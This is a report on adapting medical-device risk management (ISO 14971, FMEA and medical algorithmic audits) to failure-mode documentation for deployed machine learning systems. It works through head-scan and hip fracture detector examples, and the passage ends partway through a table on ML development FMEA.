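# Failure-mode documentation for deployed machine learning systems: what medical device regulation offers

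## The medical device risk file and the terms it uses

A failure-mode file is the maintained set of records on how one deployed system fails. Each record covers one failure mode or hazard and describes the conditions under which the system goes wrong, the harm that can follow, the measures against it and the evidence that those measures work. The systems in this report use machine learning, so their behaviour comes from patterns in training data and not from rules a programmer wrote. Makers of medical devices have kept comparable files for more than two decades, and regulators in the United States and Europe now expect to see them.

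The file describes a deployed system, not a model. Suppose two hospitals install the same model, which looks for bleeding in head scans and moves suspicious scans to the front of the radiologists' queue (the example and its numbers are illustrative). At the first hospital, radiologists work round the clock and no scan waits longer than ten minutes, so a patient whose bleed the model misses is delayed by only a few minutes. At the second, few radiologists work at night, so that patient may wait until morning. The second hospital also has an older scanner, so the model may miss different bleeds there. Because the users, inputs and safeguards differ, a single file could not describe both hospitals correctly.

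*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient at a set rate. A pump's safety depends on whether staff enter the right dose, whether its alarms mislead them, how much time pressure they are under and how sensitive the patient is, so the same technical failure can matter a great deal in one setting and little in another. This argument rests on reasoning about how harm occurs rather than on a comparison of hospitals, but it is hard to dispute.

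A device maker keeps one risk file for a type of device, or for a family of similar types, and describes in it the intended users and settings. The same file covers every hospital that fits the description, but it largely leaves out what a particular hospital does with the device. Keeping a separate file for each deployment goes beyond device regulation and extends its method to cover that gap.

### From a failure to a harm

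The vocabulary comes from *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), an International Organization for Standardization standard known in the industry as ISO 14971. One chain of events is enough to introduce the terms.

Suppose the head-scan model tends to miss thin bleeds along the inside of the skull. This tendency is a *failure mode*, a repeated failure under conditions that someone can describe. A single missed bleed with no pattern behind it is just an error. The *hazard*, which ISO 14971 defines as a "potential source of harm", is the false all-clear. The *hazardous situation* is a patient's exposure to that hazard, which happens when someone with a bleed waits while staff treat the scan as routine. *Harm* is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Here it is the brain damage that earlier treatment would have prevented.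 *Risk* is the combination of the probability of that harm and its severity. If the hospital adds a timer that moves any unread scan to the top of the list after thirty minutes, the risk that remains is the *residual risk*.

The chain can break at more than one point. Most missed bleeds may do no lasting damage, because a radiologist happens to look at the scan in time or the bleed stops by itself. The chain also doesn't have to start with a fault. The guidance that accompanies ISO 14971, adopted word for word in India as *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2023), gives the example of a defibrillator, which shocks the patient when it is working correctly. Similarly, a model with a known miss rate can meet its specification in full and still leave some patients in a hazardous situation.

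The guidance distinguishes random faults, such as a part that wears out, from systematic ones. A systematic fault causes a failure every time a particular combination of inputs or conditions arises, and has no effect otherwise. One of its examples is a hepatitis test whose antibody does not detect some variants of the virus. This is very similar to a model that does not detect thin bleeds, and most failure modes of machine learning systems look more like this than like a worn-out part.

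### Intended use, misuse and hazards

Jos van Vroonhoven, in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, divides the process into six steps: planning, risk assessment, risk control, evaluation of the overall residual risk, a review before release, and the collection of information during production and use. What the maker learns from use can reopen any earlier step. Van Vroonhoven works at Philips and convened the international working group on the standard.

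During planning, the maker has to decide how much risk is acceptable before estimating any risks, because the estimates could otherwise influence the threshold. ISO 14971 doesn't set an acceptable level. The maker's top management sets a policy, which has to take account of regulations, relevant standards, the state of the art and the known concerns of those affected. Two makers could therefore judge the same risk differently and both comply with the standard.

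Assessment starts from the *intended use*, the maker's statement of what the device is for. It normally covers the medical condition, the patients, the part of the body, the users, the setting and the principle by which the device works. For the head-scan model, the maker might state that it is for use by qualified radiologists in hospital emergency departments, on adults with suspected head injury, and only to order the queue. A narrow statement limits the situations that the maker must analyse.

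The maker must also consider *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which means use, deliberate or accidental, that the maker did not intend but that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". A radiologist who gradually comes to treat unflagged scans as clean is misusing the head-scan model in this sense, and so is a department that runs it on children. Sabotage usually falls outside the analysis, though van Vroonhoven notes that makers can reasonably foresee attacks by hackers.

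The maker next identifies the hazards, and the Bureau of Indian Standards guidance has a long list of questions to help. One is whether the device is "interpretative", meaning that it draws conclusions from data. If so, the maker should consider the algorithm, its confidence limits and any unintended applications of it. The guidance expressly discourages makers from using the list as a checklist. For each hazard, the maker then works out the sequences of events that could expose somebody to it, both when the device is working normally and when something has failed. One hazard can lead to several hazardous situations, and each of those to several harms. Van Vroonhoven advises treating these as separate risks, because a milder harm that happens often can be a larger risk than a grave one that rarely happens.

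### Estimating the probability of harm

To estimate a risk, the maker assigns a severity and a probability. It is common to split the probability of harm, P, into two factors:

P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. Suppose that 2 head scans in 100 show a thin bleed and that the model misses half of these. P1 is then 0.01. If 1 in 20 of the patients left waiting suffers lasting damage from the wait, P2 is 0.05. The probability of harm per scan is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, so over 20,000 scans the hospital should expect 200 hazardous situations and 10 harms. These numbers are illustrative, and 10 is an average. One run of 20,000 scans could easily bring 6 harms and another 14.

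Separating P1 from P2 shows which probability a control reduces. A retrained model that misses a quarter of thin bleeds instead of half would lower P1 to 0.005 and the expected harms to 5. The thirty-minute timer doesn't reduce the model's misses, but if it cuts P2 from 0.05 to 0.005, the expected harms fall to 1.

P1 is often the product of several probabilities. In the guidance's worked example, a user receives a shock from a wire inside a device. For this to happen, the insulation has to crack (probability 0.01) and fall off the wire (0.10), and the user has to connect and switch on the device (0.10) and then remove the cover (0.10), so P1 is 1 in 100,000. P2 depends on the harm, and is 0.10 for discomfort, 0.01 for a burn and 0.001 for death.

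That multiplication assumes that the events are independent, which is a dangerous assumption with machine learning systems. Say the model misses half of all thin bleeds and a tired radiologist misses one in five. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss one thin bleed in ten. But the bleeds that the model misses may well be the faint ones, which people find hard too. If the radiologist misses two in five of the bleeds that the model misses, both will miss one thin bleed in five, twice the rate given by simple multiplication.

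Some practitioners think the split is of little use. In the forum exchange *Probability of Occurrence* (Bills and O'Leary, 2023), O'Leary calls it "pedagogical and not practical" and points out that the annex of ISO 14971 that describes it creates no requirements. O'Leary is right about the annex, and the guidance also treats the split as optional. It still seems worth keeping for a deployed model, because the two factors need different evidence. A hospital can estimate P1 by having someone reread a sample of unflagged scans, but it has to follow up the patients to estimate P2. If it knows only one factor, the guidance allows it to set the other to 1 to be cautious. Setting P2 to 1 in the example would give 200 expected harms, which is at least enough to show that the risk needs attention.

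Makers often cannot estimate a probability, and the guidance gives software failure as its first example. Programming mistakes do not develop through wear at a measurable rate, and experts have not agreed on a method for quantifying systematic faults. The maker then judges the risk on severity alone and tries to prevent the hazardous situation or keep it from leading to harm. If neither is possible, the maker tries to make the harm less severe. The maker must also use a more rigorous development process when the possible harm is more severe, on the presumption that careful design and testing leave fewer faults. A trained model is partly an exception because its developers can measure how often it errs on test cases, but that rate applies to a hospital only as far as the hospital's scans resemble the test cases.

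Evaluation means comparing each estimate with the criteria in the plan. Many makers use a grid with severity along one side and probability along the other. On the guidance's example scale of five levels, a probability of 0.0005 counts as "probable", the second highest level, and 0.00005 as "occasional". If a risk doesn't meet the criteria, the maker has to control it.

### Why a warning comes last

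ISO 14971 ranks the possible controls by priority. The maker should first try to make the design inherently safe, then add protective measures, and only then rely on information for safety, which covers warnings, instructions and training. The first three rows below come from the Bureau of Indian Standards guidance, and the last applies the same order to the illustrative head-scan model.

| Device and hazardous situation | Inherently safe design | Protective measure | Information for safety |
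|---|---|---|---|
| Single-use syringe: someone reuses it on another patient | Syringe that destroys itself after use | Clear indication of first use | Warning against reuse |
| Ventilator: software failure causes excessive pressure in the airway | Blower that cannot deliver high pressure | Over-pressure valve | Instruction to use only the maker's breathing hose |
| Blood analyser: a wrong result reaches the clinician | Self-calibration | Calibrators traceable to a reference | Instruction to verify the calibration |
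| Head-scan model: a patient with a missed bleed waits | Model alerts a second radiologist and leaves the main queue alone | Timer that moves unread scans to the top | Instruction to read unflagged trauma scans promptly |

Design comes first because if the ventilator's blower cannot produce dangerous pressure, there is no need to estimate how likely the software is to fail. A valve that releases excess pressure is nearly as good, but it is another part that can break.

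A warning leaves the hazard in place and reduces risk only if the user reads it, understands it, remembers it at the right moment and acts on it. The guidance describes a usability test of a single-use device in which users knew the correct use and understood the danger of reuse, but some were still likely to reuse the device. The maker might therefore need a control that does not depend on what users read. Warnings can also conflict, as when one instruction forbids staff to leave an unconscious patient unattended and another requires them to stand behind a screen during the X-ray. Users who face too many warnings take less notice of each. The guidance bases the ranking on "generally recognised effectiveness" and cites no measurements, but the reasons warnings can fail are clear.

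An alarm that sounds when a hazardous situation arises counts as a protective measure and ranks above a printed warning, although both depend on someone reacting.

Van Vroonhoven also distinguishes information for safety from disclosure of residual risk. Information for safety is an instruction, such as "do not use on patients under 18", and it counts as a control. Disclosure of residual risk describes what can still go wrong after all the controls are in place, such as "less accurate on patients under 18". It helps a clinician decide whether to use the device on a given patient, but it is not a control. Publishing a list of a model's weaknesses therefore discloses risks but does not control them.

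After choosing a control, the maker must verify that it is in place and, separately, that it works. Both checks also apply to warnings. The maker then estimates the risk again and looks for any new risks the control has introduced. If the risk is still too high and further reduction is not practicable, the maker may weigh it against the medical benefit, but never against commercial advantage. If the benefit does not outweigh the risk, the remaining options are to change the device, narrow its intended use or give up the project.

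### What the file holds and how it stays current

The *risk management file* is the set of documents that all this work produces. It includes:

- the plan, with the criteria for acceptable risk;
- the intended use and the foreseeable misuse;
- the hazards and hazardous situations, with the estimate for each risk and the scales behind it;
- the controls, with the results of both checks;
- the evaluation of residual risks, one by one and together;
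- the report of the review before release, and later the findings from use.

The guidance calls the file "a logical construct". Its documents may be kept in different systems and formats, as long as the maker can assemble them promptly when an auditor asks or the device changes. The file must provide *traceability*, which means that a reader can follow each hazard to the analysis of its risk, the evaluation, the controls, the proof that the controls are in place and effective, and the verdict on the remaining risk. Makers often use an index for this. For the head-scan model, one record might look as follows.

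| Part of the record | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | Model misses thin bleeds along the inside of the skull |
| Hazardous situation | Patient with a bleed waits in the routine queue |
| Harm | Brain damage from late treatment |
| First estimate | 0.01 × 0.05, or 10 expected harms in 20,000 scans |
| Control | Timer moves unread scans to the top after 30 minutes |
| Check that it is in place | Test scans left unread on the live system |
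| Check that it works | Waiting times and outcomes of patients whose bleeds the model missed |
| Residual risk | 0.01 × 0.005, or 1 expected harm in 20,000 scans |

The record has two estimates because the hospital added the timer later. When a control has been part of the design from the start, van Vroonhoven advises against estimating the risk without it, because the device has never existed without that control.

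A gap in such a record is easy to see. If the row for the second check is empty, the residual risk in the last row is a guess, however precise the figure. Gangopadhyay and colleagues make the related point that a control is difficult to justify without links to requirements and test evidence.

Once every individual risk has passed, the maker must evaluate the *overall residual risk*, meaning all the remaining risks taken together. This relies on expert judgment because the numbers can't simply be added up: the harms differ in kind, and some probabilities are well measured while others are guesses or missing. Experts may compare the device with similar ones on the market, or look at how the risks are spread over the grid. Many risks just inside the limit can make a device unacceptable even though each has passed. The experts weigh the overall risk against the benefits of the intended use,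 and the maker must tell users about any significant risks that remain.

The maker then reviews whether the plan has been carried out, and releases the device. After release, the maker must actively collect information from users, service staff, the literature and reports on similar products, and compare it with the file. If the maker finds a hazard missing from the file, harm that is more frequent or severe than estimated, or people using the device for another purpose, it returns to the relevant step and updates the file. Separate legal rules determine which events the maker must report to the authorities.

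### Where the method came from and its legal standing

Engineers developed structured risk analysis after the Second World War, mainly for aviation, spaceflight and nuclear power. One technique from that period, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), lists the ways each part or step can fail and the effects of each failure. According to van Vroonhoven, the European device directives made risk analysis an essential requirement for device makers, and a European standard, EN 1441, then set out a procedure for it. ISO adopted that text in 1998 with few changes. The first full edition of ISO 14971, in 2000, extended the process to controls and to monitoring after release. ISO published a second edition in 2007 and a third in 2019, and confirmed the third in March 2025.

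US law requires medical device makers to manage risk, but it does not require them to follow ISO 14971. The rule that took effect on 2 February 2026 incorporates ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management at device makers, and "now specifically requires risk management", according to *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US device regulator. The FDA had already recognised the 2019 edition of ISO 14971 as a consensus standard (Mezher, 2020, *FDA Recognizes New Version of ISO 14971*). A company can choose another method. But if its own procedures name ISO 14971, inspectors will hold it to that standard, according to an official's remarks in *FDA officials say risk management is biggest hurdle for inspections under QMSR*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

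FDA inspections evaluate risk management, according to the agency's Karen Masley-Joseph. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Risk management systems should be constantly evolving, FDA official says*, reports that it remains the top reason for citing device makers over quality requirements. So the FDA does enforce the obligation, and a fair number of companies still fall short of it.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to run a quality management system that addresses risk management. They generally show compliance by following harmonised standards, which creates a presumption that they meet the corresponding legal requirements. The European version of ISO 14971 is one such standard (Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran, 2025, *Navigating the EU AI Act*).

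### Risk in general AI standards, and model cards

ISO 14971 uses the word "risk" in a different sense from general AI governance. ISO (2026), in a final draft of guidance on machine learning in medical devices, notes that the general AI standards define risk as "the effect of uncertainties on objectives", and considers that definition useful for managing an organisation or a business. Under it, a late product launch or a lawsuit is a risk. Neither is a risk under ISO 14971, which excludes business risk and covers only harm.

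A register built on objectives depends on whose objectives they are. If a hospital group wants shorter average waiting times and the head-scan model delivers them, the few patients who wait all night may barely show in such a register, whereas they are the main entry in a device file. The device definition of harm is also limited. It covers damage to health, property or the environment, and a hiring system that wrongly rejects qualified applicants does not obviously cause any of these. Anyone who uses the method outside medicine has to decide first what else will count as harm.

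A failure-mode file also differs from a *model card*, the short document that many developers publish with a model to describe its training data, intended uses, test results and known limitations. Developers write the card for anyone who might adopt the model, usually without being able to know who that will be. A card for the head-scan model might report that the model finds 95 per cent of large bleeds and 50 per cent of thin ones. This is a valuable starting point for a record because it identifies a failure mode and helps to estimate P1. The card cannot supply P2, which depends on how long an unflagged scan waits, because only the hospital knows that. It also cannot show whether the timer works. The hospital therefore has to write most of the file itself, even if it has a good model card.

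## Writing a failure-mode file for a system with one fixed task

The device method fits best when a system takes one type of input and gives one type of answer, and someone can later check whether the answer was right. Software that looks for hip fractures in X-rays is a good example. It can be wrong in only two ways, by missing a fracture or by raising a false alarm, and a hospital can count both because surgery or a later scan usually shows whether the hip was fractured. Nobody knows at the start which patients the software will be wrong about, and finding out takes much of the effort of writing the file.

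### What the new guidance adds for machine learning

In June 2026 ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2, on applying ISO 14971 to medical devices that use machine learning, except those that use large language models or other generative AI. It adds no new process or requirements. Much of its content comes from TIR34971, a 2023 report from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), an American standards body. *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a commentary from the testing and certification organisation NSF, describes that report as the nearest thing to a consensus for three years. ISO expanded the report's table of example hazards, which now has 15 rows. Each row lists a hazard, a foreseeable sequence of events, the resulting hazardous situation and harm, and some possible controls. The hazards include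 poor data, bias and overtrust, where users rely on the device more than its accuracy justifies.

A trained model gets its behaviour from data, so the maker has to treat the data as a possible source of hazards. In the final draft of the guidance, ISO defines *bias* as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups". This covers objects as well as people, so a model that reads images from one scanner better than images from another is biased. A model is *overfitting* when it fits its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. The usual sign is a large gap between the error rates on training and test data, but the gap is informative only if the two sets do not overlap.

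ISO also says the maker should set the acceptance criteria, the performance the finished device must reach, before development starts in earnest, so that test results cannot influence them. These are separate from the criteria for acceptable risk. A model could reach a target of 95 per cent and still leave an unacceptable risk if the other 5 per cent are patients who will die without prompt treatment.

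After release, the maker can retrain the model at planned intervals or let it learn continuously from each new patient. Continuous learning makes the file much harder to maintain, because the model in use may differ from the one the maker tested. According to NSF, the risk management plan should now state what will trigger retraining, when the maker will go back to an earlier version, and how often someone will check for drift, a gradual change in the inputs or in the model's performance. It should also give separate version numbers to the device, the model, the training data and the test data. If a record gives only the device's version, a reader cannot tell which training data produced the failure.

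An annex sets out six levels of autonomy, from manual support at level 0 to full autonomy with continuous learning at level 5. The level affects the risk because it determines whether anyone can catch a mistake. A hip fracture model that advises a doctor and one that books the operating theatre could have the same error rate but need very different controls.

The final draft also lists the people the maker needs, including specialists in machine learning, computing infrastructure, algorithm testing, software validation and usability, and somebody who knows the clinical workflow. An emergency doctor, for example, may know that staff often start treatment before the radiologist's report arrives, which a data scientist might not.

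Makers will still have to look elsewhere for measurement methods. NSF notes that the guidance raises questions such as how many patients a test needs, how reliable the labels must be and how much drift is too much, without developing answers. NSF thinks this may be appropriate for a document of this type, but warns that a well-formatted file citing the guidance at every clause might not survive serious scrutiny.

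### Failure mode and effects analysis, step by step

Manufacturers in many industries use FMEA to organise the search for failures by listing how each part or step can go wrong. The team should include people from every part of the work and usually proceeds as follows.

1. It divides the product or process into parts or steps.
2. For each one, it lists the ways in which that part or step could fail.
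3. It works out the effects of each failure, and who or what would suffer them.
4. It looks for the causes and notes any controls that already exist.
5. It rates each failure for severity, for occurrence (how often it happens) and for detection (how likely someone is to notice it in time).
6. It multiplies the ratings to get the *risk priority number*.
7. It acts on the failures with the highest numbers, and then rates them again.

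Each rating traditionally runs from 1 to 10, according to *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, a page from the Hamburg University of Technology. A failure with severity 8, occurrence 3 and detection 5 scores 8 × 3 × 5 = 120 out of a possible 1,000.

A failure that nobody will notice should get a higher detection rating than an obvious one, because it is more dangerous. The scale is easy to misread, since a high detection rating sounds like a good thing. If team members read it in opposite directions, the resulting numbers will be meaningless, so the file should state which way the scale runs.

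FMEA also covers less than ISO 14971 requires, because it starts from failures. Suppose the hip model correctly classifies the top of the thigh bone as intact, but a doctor takes this to mean that nothing is broken and sends home a patient with a cracked pelvis. No component failed, so the case might never appear in an FMEA. The maker has to find it by considering hazards and foreseeable misuse.

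### A hip fracture detector that outperformed radiologists

The best worked example in medical machine learning is *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022), a study of a neural network that detects fractures at the top of the thigh bone. The team had trained the network on 45,786 hip images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital, about 11 per cent of which showed a fracture. They tested it before any clinical use, so the study contains no patient outcomes.

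The main comparison covered 200 hips with a fracture and 200 without, all from emergency patients whose images were not used in training. The researchers used surgical records, X-ray reports and follow-up scans to determine which hips were fractured. Five radiologists read the same images on diagnostic-quality monitors.

The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen fractured hip gets a higher score than a randomly chosen intact one. The model did very well, reaching 0.994 compared with 0.969 for the radiologists. The comparison was somewhat hard on the radiologists, who had no clinical information and got credit for a fracture only if they called it definite. Their figure rose to 0.985 when the researchers also counted "likely fracture" answers as fractures.

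To use such a model, a hospital needs a threshold, or *operating point*, above which a score counts as a fracture. The researchers set it at 0.62. They chose this value on the development data to match the *sensitivity* (the share of fractures found) of the best human reader, according to Oakden-Rayner's doctoral thesis, *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (2022), which includes an earlier version of the paper. At 0.62 the model found 95.5 per cent of the fractures and correctly cleared 99.5 per cent of the intact hips (its *specificity*).

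The researchers then ran the unchanged model on 81 hips from Stanford University Medical Center in California.

| Test set and threshold | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adelaide, 400 hips, 0.62 | 0.994 | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| Stanford, 81 hips, 0.62 | 0.980 | 75.0% | 100.0% |
| Stanford, same hips, 0.0001 | 0.980 | 97.4% | 87.8% |

At Stanford the model missed 10 of the 40 fractures, although its AUC had hardly changed. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues concluded that this would make it "clinically unusable" there. Forty fractures is a small sample, so a standard 95 per cent interval for the sensitivity is wide, from about 60 to 86 per cent. But even the top of that range is well below the Adelaide figure.

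A model can keep its AUC and still lose sensitivity, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while sensitivity depends on how many fractures score above the threshold, here 0.62. Suppose fractures score 0.9 and 0.7 at one hospital and intact hips 0.2, and at the next hospital these become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.01. The order is still perfect and the AUC is still 1, but no fracture passes the threshold. In the thesis, Oakden-Rayner writes that the team had no reasonable explanation for the loss of sensitivity, since a model that keeps its AUC should apparently keep its sensitivity too. The lower scores at Stanford account for the loss, but the study could not establish why they were so much lower.

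Lowering the threshold to 0.0001 restored the sensitivity but caused more false alarms. However, the researchers picked this value after seeing the Stanford results and measured its performance on the same images. ISO's rule on acceptance criteria is meant to prevent this, although the researchers label the analysis as post hoc. A hospital that wanted to use the model would have to choose a threshold on some of its own images and test it on others.

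### The five stages of a medical algorithmic audit

Testing at a second hospital revealed the threshold problem. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022), published in the same journal, describes the procedure the researchers used to look for others. The procedure adapts a framework by Raji and colleagues for audits inside technology companies, and its stages are scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Either a developer or a hospital can carry it out, though a hospital can only change how staff use the model, not the model itself. In this case the audit wasn't independent, because Oakden-Rayner carried it out after helping to develop the model.

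**Scoping** starts with the intended use. The hip model is meant to detect fractures, after which patients are admitted under the orthopaedic team and have further imaging if necessary. Liu and colleagues add a statement of *intended impact*, the improvement the hospital hopes for, which here includes faster surgery and fewer unnecessary scans. Two hospitals that bought the same model for different reasons would have to count different things as failures. The auditor also names any outcome that must never happen.

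**Mapping** covers the software and the clinical task around it. The auditor traces what happens before an image reaches the model and what staff do with the output, and notes which patients or images are unusual. The auditor also does the first part of the FMEA at this stage, producing a ranked list of risks to test.

**Artifact collection** means gathering earlier test results, a description of each dataset, a model card and, if possible, the model itself. Liu and colleagues give low priority to the complete training data, because errors on training data often have little to do with errors in use. A description of that data is more useful, since the model is more likely to fail on groups that are scarce in it. They also think an auditor rarely needs the model's code, because submitting new cases and seeing the answers gives most of the benefit.

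In the hip audit, the auditor had the test images, the model and its design documents. A hospital that buys a commercial product often has much less. It may not even have reliable answers to compare the outputs with, because nobody routinely checks every case. In that case, Liu and colleagues suggest using incident registers and user complaints, as long as the file states how incomplete these are.

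### Testing: three ways to find a failure mode

In an **exploratory error analysis**, a specialist reviews every error and looks for what the cases have in common. The hip model made ten errors on the 400 hips, missing nine fractures and raising one false alarm. The radiologist who reviewed them noticed that several involved abnormal bones. The team then searched all 400 images and found six hips with either Paget's disease, which distorts the structure of bone, or a severely deformed femoral head. The model was wrong on three of the six, with two missed fractures and its only false alarm. Its error rate on these hips was 50 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent overall.

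Going back to label all 400 images was essential because a reviewer who looks only at errors cannot know how many abnormal hips the sample contained. Three errors among abnormal hips would mean little if there had been a hundred such hips.

With only six hips, a 95 per cent interval for the error rate runs from roughly 19 to 81 per cent. The observed 50 per cent is probably also too high, because the auditor picked out this group after seeing that it contained errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reply that the audit is meant to discover possible problems, not to prove them statistically. That seems right, so the file should record "suspected failure mode, 3 errors in 6 hips" rather than "50 per cent error rate in Paget's disease", which would mislead most readers.

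The model also missed a badly displaced fracture that any doctor would have seen. Heat maps of the regions that most influenced the model suggested that it relies mainly on the inner edge of the bone, where doctors look for a smooth curve called Shenton's line. In this patient, the broken pieces happened to form a plausible curve. This could be a failure mode, but the researchers rightly say that little can be learned from a single case. For now, it belongs in a list of errors to watch.

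**Subgroup testing** measures performance separately for different groups. Some groups come from ordinary patient data, such as age and sex. Others depend on the task and usually need a specialist to label them. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that detects a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without. Chest drains treat collapsed lungs, so the model had partly learned to recognise patients whom doctors had already diagnosed, and it performed worse on undiagnosed patients, who needed it most.

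The hip model's results on these tests looked reassuring. It did better than the radiologists in every group except the nine subtle fractures, where its AUC was 0.964 and theirs was 0.982. The researchers had no data on race or ethnicity, so they could not test for differences there. Nobody had thought of Paget's disease in advance, so nothing in the planned groups pointed to it. Oakden-Rayner says in the University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (2022) that the findings "were only detected via audit".

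The AUCs in the subgroup tables also don't show how many fractures the model misses at its threshold of 0.62. The AUC was 1.000 for fractures with moderate and with severe displacement, yet the model missed a badly displaced one. This can happen if that fracture scored higher than the intact hips but still below 0.62. A hospital should therefore ask for each group's sensitivity at the threshold it will use, as well as the AUC.

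**Adversarial testing** means changing the input on purpose to see what changes the answer. Liu and colleagues cite work by DeGrave and colleagues on a model that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The position of the patient's shoulders or the letter marking left or right on the film could mislead it. The hip researchers list no such test among their methods, but one could be based on the displaced fracture. Somebody could edit images so that the outer edge of the bone is clearly broken and the inner curve is intact, then count how many the model misses. That would show whether the single error was part of a pattern.

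### Reflection, and one complete record

In the last stage, **reflection**, the auditor decides what to do about the findings. A developer can retrain the model with more cases of the difficult type, move the threshold or narrow the intended use. A hospital can add human checks or stop using the model for some or all patients. For the hip model, the auditors recommended monitoring false alarms in deformed hips further and excluding such hips from the intended use if the problem was confirmed. Exclusion works only if staff can recognise these patients before the model processes the image. Liu and colleagues also warn that excluding patients could lead to worse care for some groups, for example if patients with Paget's disease had to wait longer for a diagnosis.

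The record below is for a hypothetical hospital that wants to use the model. The findings come from the study, but the ratings and arrangements are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | Model misses fractures in hips with abnormal bone |
| Trigger condition | Paget's disease of the pelvis or femur, or severe deformity of the femoral head |
| Cause | Unknown. Such hips may be too rare in the training data |
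| Effect on the patient | Late diagnosis and surgery, with a higher risk of complications and death |
| Severity | 4 of 4: could cause injury or death |
| Occurrence | 2 of 4: expected five or six times a year |
| Detection | Not scored. Nothing alerts staff to a miss, and treatment decisions often come before the radiologist's report |
| Risk priority number | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Control | Radiographer marks hips with visible abnormality; the system gives no result for them and a radiologist reads them at once |
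| Owner | Head of emergency radiology |
| Evidence | Errors on 3 of 6 such hips, against 10 of 400 overall. Not yet confirmed in a larger sample. Control not yet tested |
| Version | Model as audited in 2022, threshold 0.62 |
| Review trigger | New model or threshold, new X-ray equipment, any missed fracture in abnormal bone, or 12 months |

The occurrence rating comes from a calculation. Suppose the model reads 4,000 hips a year. In the study, 1.5 per cent of hips had abnormal bone, which would be 60 a year. About 14 per cent of hips in the emergency department's X-rays were fractured, so roughly 8 of the 60 would have fractures. The model missed two of the three fractures in abnormal bone, and at that rate it would miss five or six a year. On the audit's scale, a score of 1 is for events that happen at most once in six months, so this failure scores 2. Every step is based on a handful of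 cases, but writing the steps down lets the next person correct them.

The 12-month review is included for the same reason. By then the hospital would have seen about 60 abnormal hips, ten times as many as the study. If half of the model's answers were still wrong, the interval around that figure would have narrowed to roughly 38 to 62 per cent. If only two or three were wrong, the hospital could reconsider the control. To find out, it would have to keep running the model on these hips without showing staff the results.

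The evidence field also records that the control is untested. It relies on a radiographer noticing the abnormality, and some cases of Paget's disease are subtle. The developers had already built software that recognises metal implants and withholds those hips from the model. A similar filter for abnormal bone would depend less on busy people, but it could also fail, so it would need its own record.

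The threshold problem needs a separate record because its trigger, control and owner are different. The trigger is the move to a new hospital, and the control is to set and test a local threshold before anyone relies on the model. Of 4,000 hips, about 560 would be fractured. The model would miss about 25 of these at the Adelaide sensitivity and 140 at the Stanford sensitivity, and the latter is one every two or three days. With a severity of 4 and an occurrence of 3, the risk priority number is 12, and the hospital should deal with this before Paget's disease.

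### Why the risk priority number only ranks

The number is meant for that comparison. Liu and colleagues describe it as an arbitrary value that ranks risks and provides a baseline for the next audit, and they state firmly that it does not measure safety.

A second risk at the same hospital is delay. The model does not read hips with metal implants, which made up 27 per cent of the hips in the Adelaide archive, so staff have to wait for a radiologist each time. For every 4,000 hips the model reads, there would be about 1,500 it doesn't, or four a day. The scale defines several times a day as occurrence 4, so if the team rates the delay at severity 2, the risk priority number is 2 × 4 = 8. Missed fractures in abnormal bone also score 4 × 2 = 8, even though they can kill someone and the delay is only a daily inconvenience.

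The ratings are ranks, but multiplying them treats them as quantities. An occurrence rating of 1 means at most two events a year and a rating of 4 means perhaps a thousand, so the frequency is about 500 times higher while the score is only four times higher. Severity has the same problem, because nobody has shown that a death is twice as bad as whatever the team rated 2. The probability estimates in ISO 14971 avoid this problem, because a probability of 0.0005 is ten times 0.00005. The standard also keeps severity separate from probability instead of combining them into one figure.

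Liu and colleagues therefore reject any threshold for an acceptable score. If the hospital accepted every score below 10, it would accept the missed fractures in abnormal bone without considering them further. A threshold would also encourage teams to adjust their ratings to meet it. The team could lower the Stanford problem's score from 12 to 8 by changing its occurrence rating from 3 to 2, without making patients any safer. The ratings are subjective enough to make this tempting. Whether different teams arrive at similar ratings is a separate question.

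The hospital still has to decide which risks it can accept, using the criteria in its risk management plan and considering severity and probability separately. Liu and colleagues also recommend "hard stops", levels of measured performance agreed in advance below which staff immediately take the system out of use. A rule such as "stop if sensitivity falls below 90 per cent" differs from a limit on the risk priority number because a sensitivity of 90 per cent has a definite meaning for patients.

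The auditors of the hip model left detection out of the score because staff could not easily have noticed most of the failures in the existing workflow, so nearly every risk would have received the same rating. If every risk gets a 4 for detection, scores of 12 and 8 become 48 and 32, and their order stays the same. This reasoning holds only until the hospital adds controls. Once a radiologist promptly checks some groups of patients and not others, detection differs between risks. Leaving it out would then hide the control's effect, which is a good reason to describe detection in words even when nobody scores it.

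### Recording failures of the development process

Developers can apply FMEA to the process that produces a model as well as to the finished product. Car makers already do this with their production lines. In *Introducing the ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025) applied it to model development at Torc, which develops self-driving trucks. They found that the safety standards for autonomous vehicles call for rigour in machine learning but hardly specify how to achieve it.

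Their method divides development into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from use. For each step a free, ready-filled template lists possible failures, their causes and established good practice against them. The team adds the usual ratings for severity, occurrence and detection, and names an owner for each action. Some typical entries are:

| Development step | What can go wrong | Suggested practice |
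|---|---|---|
| Collect data | Data arrive late and no longer match the season | Set limits on when and where to collect |
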